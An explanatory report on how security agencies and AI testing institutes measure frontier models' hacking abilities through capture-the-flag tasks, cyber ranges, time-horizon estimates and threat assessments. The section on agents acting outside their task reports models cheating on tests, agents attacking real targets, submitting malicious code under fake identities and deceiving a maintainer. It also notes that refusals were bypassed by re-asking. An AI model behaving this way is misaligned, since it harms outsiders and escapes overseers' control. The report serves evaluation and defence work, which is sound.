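# How national cybersecurity and signals-intelligence agencies evaluate the hacking abilities of frontier AI models

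## Which agencies are involved, and why do they test AI models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. These models write and check code, and a model that can spot a mistake in a program can often work out how to use it to break in. This skill is usually called offensive cyber capability, which means how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, alone or for a human user. A British government institute has measured this capability since 2023. By 2026, governments had also involved agencies that spy on foreign networks or protect their own, including the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain.

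A company can use a model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own software, but a criminal or foreign state can use the same model to find and exploit them. A government that tests a model before release has some chance to prepare for such attacks.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a computer do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a program or message that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is the correction that the software's makers release. A zero-day is a vulnerability the makers do not yet know about, so called because they have had zero days to fix it.

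One flaw that came to light in April 2026, in the operating system OpenBSD, went through the whole cycle. OpenBSD has a reputation for security, and some organisations run their firewalls on it. In 1998 its programmers added a feature that lets one computer tell another exactly which parts of a transmission have arrived. Their code checked that the end of each reported range made sense but didn't check the beginning. This mistake was harmless on its own, but together with a second one nearby it formed a vulnerability. The exploit was a message containing impossible numbers, which a stranger could send to crash the machine remotely.

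*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's staff put a copy of the software in a sealed-off environment, asked the model to look for a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, guess at possible flaws and run the program to test its guesses. A successful run ends with a bug report and a sample exploit. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers, who patched it.

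A patch protects only the machines that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes publicly known flaws, called N-days, more dangerous in some ways than zero-days. So a model can do damage without discovering new flaws, if it turns recent patches into exploits faster than organisations install them.

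Publicly sold models come with safeguards, which are training and filters that make them refuse or block harmful requests. Security agencies usually want to know what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, which they can learn by testing it with the safeguards switched off. Testing with them on shows how well they hold. Developers often give the American testing institute models with weakened safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

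### Spies, defenders and testers

A signals-intelligence agency collects intelligence from communications and computer networks, which often means getting into systems against their owners' wishes. A cyber defence agency protects networks and advises the public. Civilian AI testing institutes are much newer and study AI models in general, including their hacking abilities.

Several English-speaking countries combine signals intelligence and cyber defence in one agency. The NSA, part of the US Department of War, handles foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and also "enables computer network operations", according to its *Mission & Combat Support*. Its defensive arm protects national security systems, beginning with defence contractors and weapons, and the NSA lists combined defensive and offensive operations among that arm's functions. In Britain, the NCSC advises businesses and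 the public and helps when an attack succeeds. It is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, and says it was formed by merging parts of GCHQ and MI5.

Under the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019), a single agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), gathers foreign intelligence, protects information systems and carries out both defensive and "active" cyber operations. CSE's *Mandate* describes active operations as work to disrupt or interfere with the abilities and activities of foreign states, groups and individuals. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which answers to the defence minister, has the same mix of roles.

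France, by contrast, favours separating offence from protection. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, dates from 2009 and sits in the Prime Minister's office. In *The French model of cybersecurity*, written while he ran the agency, Guillaume Poupard presented this clear separation as the main thing that sets France apart. A description of ANSSI on the website of leHACK, a French hacker convention, calls it a "strict separation".

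Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is also separate from the foreign intelligence service, the BND, but not from all of the country's security services. BSI's *organisational overview* describes the office as independent and neutral. Bundesdruckerei's *Tasks of Germany's cybersecurity institutions* notes that both the BSI and the federal criminal police belong to the Interior Ministry.

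The United States fits both patterns. Alongside the NSA, it has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018. CISA (2025) calls itself "America's cyber defense agency". It coordinates the protection of power, water and other critical services and has no spying role. It is currently the weaker of the two agencies in Washington. In June 2026, a House committee proposed trimming its budget while telling it to maintain or expand nearly all its work. *5 Reasons Why CISA Is Indispensable to America's Cyber Defense* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, criticises that combination.

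| State | Intelligence and attack | Defence | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA | NSA for national security systems, CISA for critical infrastructure | Joined in the NSA; CISA separate |
| Britain | GCHQ | NCSC | NCSC is part of GCHQ |
| Canada | CSE | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | The centre is part of CSE |
| Australia | ASD | ASD | One agency |
| Germany | BND | BSI | Separate |
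| France | Other state services | ANSSI | Separate |

People who favour a combined agency say that each side learns from the other, and critics see a conflict of interest.

The testing institutes are formally separate from the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and, by its own account, priority access to the leading models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and is the department's main contact for AI companies that want their models tested. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Although CAISI is a civilian body, NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in its work, a taskforce of national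 security specialists regularly gives feedback, and the agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings.

Germany is building its institute out of existing offices. Its National Security Council decided this on 8 June 2026, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues. In the first phase, the BSI handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin, a business-promotion site. The BSI is Germany's cyber defence agency, so in this case the agency does the testing itself.

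### Testing, threat assessment and the handling of flaws

Governments have three jobs to do here, and different people tend to do them.

Testing a model means giving it hacking tasks and recording how far it gets. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a benchmark that measures whether a model can build a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA was also taking a key role in the US government's voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

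Assessing the threat is a different exercise, done mostly by the cyber defence agencies, because what attackers do with a model may differ greatly from what it can do in a test. In a forecast of how AI will affect break-ins up to 2027, which leaves aside other uses such as propaganda, the NCSC warns that "technical surprise is likely". The evidence for such assessments comes from watching attackers. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread campaign, and reportedly got into several devices with stolen passwords. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the GAO, the auditors who work for the US Congress, drew that case from industry reports. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so the attacker did not need a zero-day, and testing the AI's ability to find one would have revealed little about the danger.

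The third job begins when a model finds a real flaw in software that people depend on. Defenders want the flaw patched as soon as possible, but a signals-intelligence agency may see it as a way into an adversary's network, which a patch would close. Governments use an equities process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, and AI raises the number of these decisions they may have to make.

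### What each side knows

Companies test their own models extensively, but government agencies add, among other things, experience of real intrusions. ASD's *Offensive cyber* lists network exploitation, vulnerability analysis and malware development among the agency's skills, and its staff use them in operations against foreign targets. The NCSC learns about intrusions from the victim's side, since it helps organisations recover from attacks. People who do this work know how intruders move once inside, what gives them away and which defences they simply bypass. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that governments have deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis.

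That knowledge could help fix the weak point of current tests, which is their lack of realistic defenses. When AISI tried Mythos Preview on simulated company networks, the networks had no human defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended system. Building a more realistic test requires knowing how such a system responds to an intruder. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. However, outsiders largely have to take the agencies' word for their expertise. The agencies publish little about their operations, so outsiders can hardly judge how much those operations improve a test.

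Because the companies have the model, they can examine it during training, remove its safeguards, run it thousands of times and use it on real software for weeks before anyone outside has heard of it. An agency can do none of that without an arrangement with the company. Four days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said that her office had talked with the developers about how the model worked but had not been able to test it, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, many British organisations will also rely largely on tools developed by frontier AI firms to protect themselves in the short term.

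### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

This was a specialist concern until 2026. On 7 April that year, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems first.

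Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, but was most concerned about its ability to turn them into exploits and join them into a complete attack. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody had trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every competing company was also pursuing.

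Outsiders could check little of this at the time because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published coded fingerprints of some of the flaws so that it could later prove it had the findings in April. The count of serious flaws also relied on the model's own severity ratings. Human experts had reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them, which is encouraging, but 198 is a small sample of the thousands. AISI's test was therefore valuable as a check by a body with nothing to sell. AISI found that Mythos Preview was clearly more capable than earlier models and was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

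Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back. The company said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but it mentioned no official approval. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Gordon Goldstein found it alarming that a private industry, and no government, was in a position to contain the danger. His account is exaggerated in places, but the events of April support him on that point. Anthropic has since widened access in stages, and in October 2026 it opened a three-tier programme that lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models, including the later Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks.

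A restriction by one company could not protect against these abilities for long. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the abilities of Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The White House had spent the previous year dismantling the Biden administration's AI safety measures. Axios, citing the New York Times, wrote that the White House was now considering an order that would give the federal government a formal role in vetting new models, and that some officials wanted the government to see each model first without the power to block its release.

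## How is a model's hacking ability measured, and what have the tests found?

The NSA's benchmark for AI models is classified, so outsiders learn most about government testing from AISI, which publishes its methods and many of its results. AISI tests models on short puzzles that each require a particular skill, and in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. It also uses the puzzles to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

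### Short tasks

The short tasks work like capture the flag, a game in which human hackers have long competed. The testers build a small system with a weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. The model works on the problem until it finds the string or reaches its limit. Marking is easy because the string is either right or wrong. In AISI's version, each task has clear rules and a defined path to the solution, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

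AISI has 96 of these tasks and uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Twenty-five suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

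A model gets five attempts at each task, and AISI reports the average success rate. Each attempt can use up to 2.5 million tokens, which are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. This cap limits how much work the model can do.

Scores have risen fast. In early 2024, models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the institute's first two years of testing, they completed them 50% of the time. In 2026, some of the best models got perfect scores on some tests. Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used public collection, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of single-skill challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*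 reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, almost the same as Sol. The evasion score is useful because most tests in this field include no defenders for the model to evade.

A test that every good model passes can no longer be used to rank those models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to that point. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", and lists several companies building harder tests.

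High scores on short tasks may also overstate the models' abilities. The tester has planted a weakness in a small system, so the model knows there is something to find and has little to search. The American consultancy Booz Allen compared a planted flaw with a real, previously unseen one in a large, widely used piece of software. Nearly every model did well on the planted flaw, and all nine frontier models scored zero on the real one, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. One of them analysed the right component correctly but decided it was safe. However, Booz Allen also wrote that Anthropic's frontier models had spotted the real flaw and that Mythos had understood it well enough to exploit it. It did not explain how that fits with a score of zero, so the test is weak evidence about the very best models. Mythos Preview has found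 flaws in real software, including the old one in OpenBSD, which shows that at least one model can find genuine vulnerabilities when it has enough attempts.

### Time horizons

A success rate depends on which tasks are in the set, and it stops being informative near 100%. AISI therefore also converts its results into time. It first assigns each short task the time a human expert would need, using timed expert completions for more than a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the length of task the model could complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives this length as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model.

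The 16-minute figure applies only to tasks like those in AISI's collection, with the same cap of 2.5 million tokens. It does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 could do anything an expert can do in 16 minutes, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

To estimate how fast time horizons are growing, AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizon of the most capable model at each date, which gives a doubling time. If the time horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year.

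In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026, AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 5.9 a year.

At the slower rate, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. At the faster rate, it would grow to about 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two. A government that planned around the November estimate would have been badly behind within a couple of years, even if progress had never sped up again.

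The 4.7-month doubling time rests on a small number of models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one AISI left out. That range is equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering time horizons measured over the same period by METR, a research non-profit. This gives the estimate some outside support, because software engineering is a broader skill than hacking but overlaps with it a lot.

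The next models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were both well above the trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's short tasks were no longer hard enough to settle the question. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap on tokens. AISI keeps the cap partly because, without it, models fail too few tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon, the task length at which a model starts to fail.

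The cap makes results comparable from year to year, but the published time horizons therefore understate what a model could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. The human times are also uncertain, because few experts have timed themselves on the six longest tasks. The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months are best read as describing progress up to early 2026. Growth has probably been faster since then, but this method can't measure how much faster.

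### Cyber ranges

An intruder breaking into a company has to move from one machine to the next, remember what they found on each one, and try something else when a plan fails. A cyber range tests whether a model can do this for hours without help.

Experts build one by setting up a network of simulated machines with vulnerabilities placed so that exploiting each one opens the way to the next. They give the model a starting point inside the network and a goal. AISI counts the steps the model completes, which shows how far it got even if it failed to reach the goal. The count doesn't always show why the model stopped. The model may have lacked the knowledge needed for the next step, or it may have lost track of what it was doing during a long task.

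AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimated in one publication that an expert would need 14 hours to complete it and in another that they would need about 20, so these human comparisons are rough. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer network that runs physical equipment.

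For a while, both ranges were far too hard for the models. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. The best single run by any model reached step 22, and getting that far would have taken an expert about six hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged fewer than one and a half of the seven steps.

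The paper also found that models got further when they had more tokens. Multiplying the token budget by a fixed factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time, and the researchers saw no point at which this stopped. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This requires no extra skill from the person running the model, and a 100-million-token run on Opus 4.6 cost only about $85.

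In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is a problem for anyone who treats the result of a single pre-release test as settled, because the company may keep training the model and its abilities can change noticeably under the same name.

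None of these networks had anyone defending them, and RAND argues that tests should now include active defenders.

Alias Robotics, a company that develops AI security tools, cites a 2026 paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in which AI defenders on the simulated networks cut attackers' success rate from 100% to between 0 and 55%. The results vary widely, and the company has an interest in showing that AI defence works. Still, they suggest that a perfect score on an undefended range is weak evidence that a model would succeed against an actively defended network.

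### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once its developer releases it, nobody can withdraw it, monitor its use or ban users. Users can also often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before an ability spreads to anyone who wants it.

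AISI published its first figures for the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models from China, on its short tasks and ranges, then matched each to the closed model with the most similar results. The gap is the difference between the release dates in each pair.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On The Last Ones, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

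AISI trusts the short-task figure more because it has many short tasks and only a few ranges, but the range results may matter more for security because a real attack is more like a range than a short task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never among the leading models in hacking. Both open-weight models would have looked closer to the frontier than they were if AISI had used only short tasks.

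They were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full range run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two Opus models. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

If the gap had stayed the same, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that kind of projection. It had compared open-weight models only with closed models released up to February, before the large jump in April, and it said the results could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. However, the testers made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap in July was probably a little smaller than published.

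### Agents that act outside their task

Another difficulty is that a model left to work alone towards a goal may reach it in a way the testers didn't intend. AISI calls it cheating when a model takes an action outside the scope of its task, and found that every model it checked had attempted this. The Decoder reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one of them, GPT-5.4, had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

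A model that cheats can seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal the cheating, and its written reasoning often doesn't mention it. Testers have to check what the model did, which takes much longer than checking whether it found the flag.

In July 2026, agents in an AISI test used the internet to act against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. Agents acted against real targets in 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

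In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who approves changes, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the test systems and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, the activity had been going on for up to three days. The team caught it through general monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

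AISI attributes what happened partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to a faulty prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AISI also accepts part of the blame, because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and did not reconsider soon enough. It remains unsure when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

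In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra, like Mythos 5, had created fake identities and submitted malicious code. This time, the software projects were simulated and no real systems were involved.

AISI disclosed the July incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. OpenAI, which had heard from AISI on 3 August, promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other companies to agree on safer ways of testing.

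On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its work. It had made three changes, with support from the NCSC, which AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- Agents no longer get open internet access by default. Staff have to justify it, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring follows each test as it runs, so that it can flag or block an action outside the task before the damage is done.
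- The design of a test now starts from the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. Staff also check that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

These changes reduce the danger to outsiders, but the first also makes tests a little less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access.

### Zero Energy

By then AISI had been working on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

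The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route for the models to find. It also protected the network much as a careful company would. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate areas for the company's everyday business, management systems and research. Administrators use a dedicated machine for sensitive work, traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines automatically looks for attacks. The models started without login details and, this time, had no internet access. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research area, with no further guidance.

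AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. The figures below come from its technical report, as relayed by Zorz and by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
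| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used those numbers, but a typical run took about three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it, so the comparison doesn't show how fast a human attacker would have been.

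AISI had expected the range to last much longer. It seems to have been most surprised by how the models worked. The models treated the network as a research problem, ran experiments to test their ideas about where it might be weak, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in any earlier range. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to review their risk assessments.

AISI acknowledges important limits to the result. One is that an error in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, when they should first have had to break into machines on the outside. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an intruder who already has a foothold. Zero Energy therefore shows that these models can get from a foothold to full control of a well-protected research network, but not that they could have broken in. The next version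 of the range will test starts from outside and from a foothold separately.

The automated protection was running, but there was no security team to investigate alerts or cut off an intruder. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given such a team plenty of time to respond. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A real company could be easier to attack because there is more for an intruder to find, or harder because there is more to search through.

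Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. In AISI's tests, the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, every time it finished. The use of different targets may partly explain this apparent conflict. Zero Energy was also not fully hardened, given the head start, the missing Windows protections and the absence of defenders.

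AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. The safeguards help but do not block everything. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

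In other ways, the test may have understated what the models can do. More tokens, better software around the model or a skilled person steering it could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. AISI also says they support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. One criterion for that category is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

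Even with these reservations, the Zero Energy results are strong evidence of rapid progress. In April, the best model completed a weakly defended network with a planted route in 3 of 10 attempts. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra completed a much better protected network, with no planted route, in all 12 attempts. AISI can't say exactly how much harder the second range is, so the result can't be used to calculate a new doubling time. AISI has run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so outsiders don't know how Anthropic's latest models would do, or whether any open-weight model could get past the first defences.

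## How do the agencies assess the threat, and have they been right?

Test results alone don't show how much danger AI adds in practice, so agencies also write threat assessments. The NCSC has published three on AI, in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026, and much of the first two can now be checked against events.

### How an assessment works

A threat assessment is a judgement about what people will do, and it draws on more varied evidence than a repeatable test. In one such test, AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range 12 times and counted the successes. For its assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) lists classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and public sources. The agency's incident team also received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support (Constantin, 2026, in *NCSC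 annual review*).

An assessment also has to consider who is using the AI. In January 2024, the NCSC sorted attackers into highly capable states, a middle group that included organised criminals, and novices, and rated how much AI would help each group at each stage of an attack. It expected AI to help novices a lot with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) but not at all with moving through a network once inside.

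The NCSC uses a fixed set of terms to express how likely its judgements are, and each term stands for a range of probabilities. The scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for British government analysts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
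| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Some of these terms mean higher odds than readers might expect. A "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance, and something "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten.

That makes it hard to show that a single forecast was wrong. The proper check is to collect many forecasts that used the same word and count how many came true. The NCSC has made too few forecasts about AI for that, and they overlap. Readers can still judge whether each one pointed in the right direction and was precise enough to test.

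Outsiders can't check the evidence behind the May 2025 assessment, because the published version gives the conclusions without the underlying intelligence. When it came out, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor.

### The January 2024 assessment

The main forecast in the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Later that year, NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were already using AI to do both. This is probably true, but the NCSC was assessing its own forecast. The forecast also gave no figure, and scoring it would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without AI.

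The NCSC also expected AI to make it easier for novices to break into systems and gather information. The February 2026 campaign, in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords, fits that forecast well. But it came just after the two-year forecast period ended, and one case can't show how common such attacks had become.

The assessment was more cautious about the harder parts of hacking. It predicted that finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through networks would continue to depend on human experts, and that AI would highly likely help only attackers who were already capable. Test results from the period support this, since models completed only part of AISI's simulated company attack and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely turned a flaw into a working exploit. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so far more often, even for engineers with no security training.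 This would have started to cast doubt on the forecast, but the period it covered had ended shortly before.

The NCSC had based its forecast on the assumption of no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI with a sweeping effect on society. It said that such a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and zero-days.

Its fourth checkable forecast was that AI was highly likely to further shorten the time between a security update and the first attacks on machines without it, which was already shrinking. By May 2025, the NCSC put the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation at days. It did not say how much of the change was due to AI, so the forecast was right about the direction, but AI's role remains unproven.

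### The May 2025 assessment and the rise in attacks

The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, made several forecasts that are easier to check:

- AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which would increase attacks on systems that lacked the latest patches.
- Growth in attacks would highly likely come from better versions of existing techniques, with no new kinds of attack.
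- Skilled criminals would highly likely work on getting around the safeguards of available models and of AI tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and find the weak points. They would then sell the results as a service.
- Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, were unlikely by 2027.

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out an attack with hacking tools. Security professionals had built these frameworks to test defences. Attackers ran them on cheap open-weight models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

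The NCSC named six frameworks and said Artex was attracting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used Artex to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster than unaided human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. They don't exploit new kinds of weakness, and they are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter.

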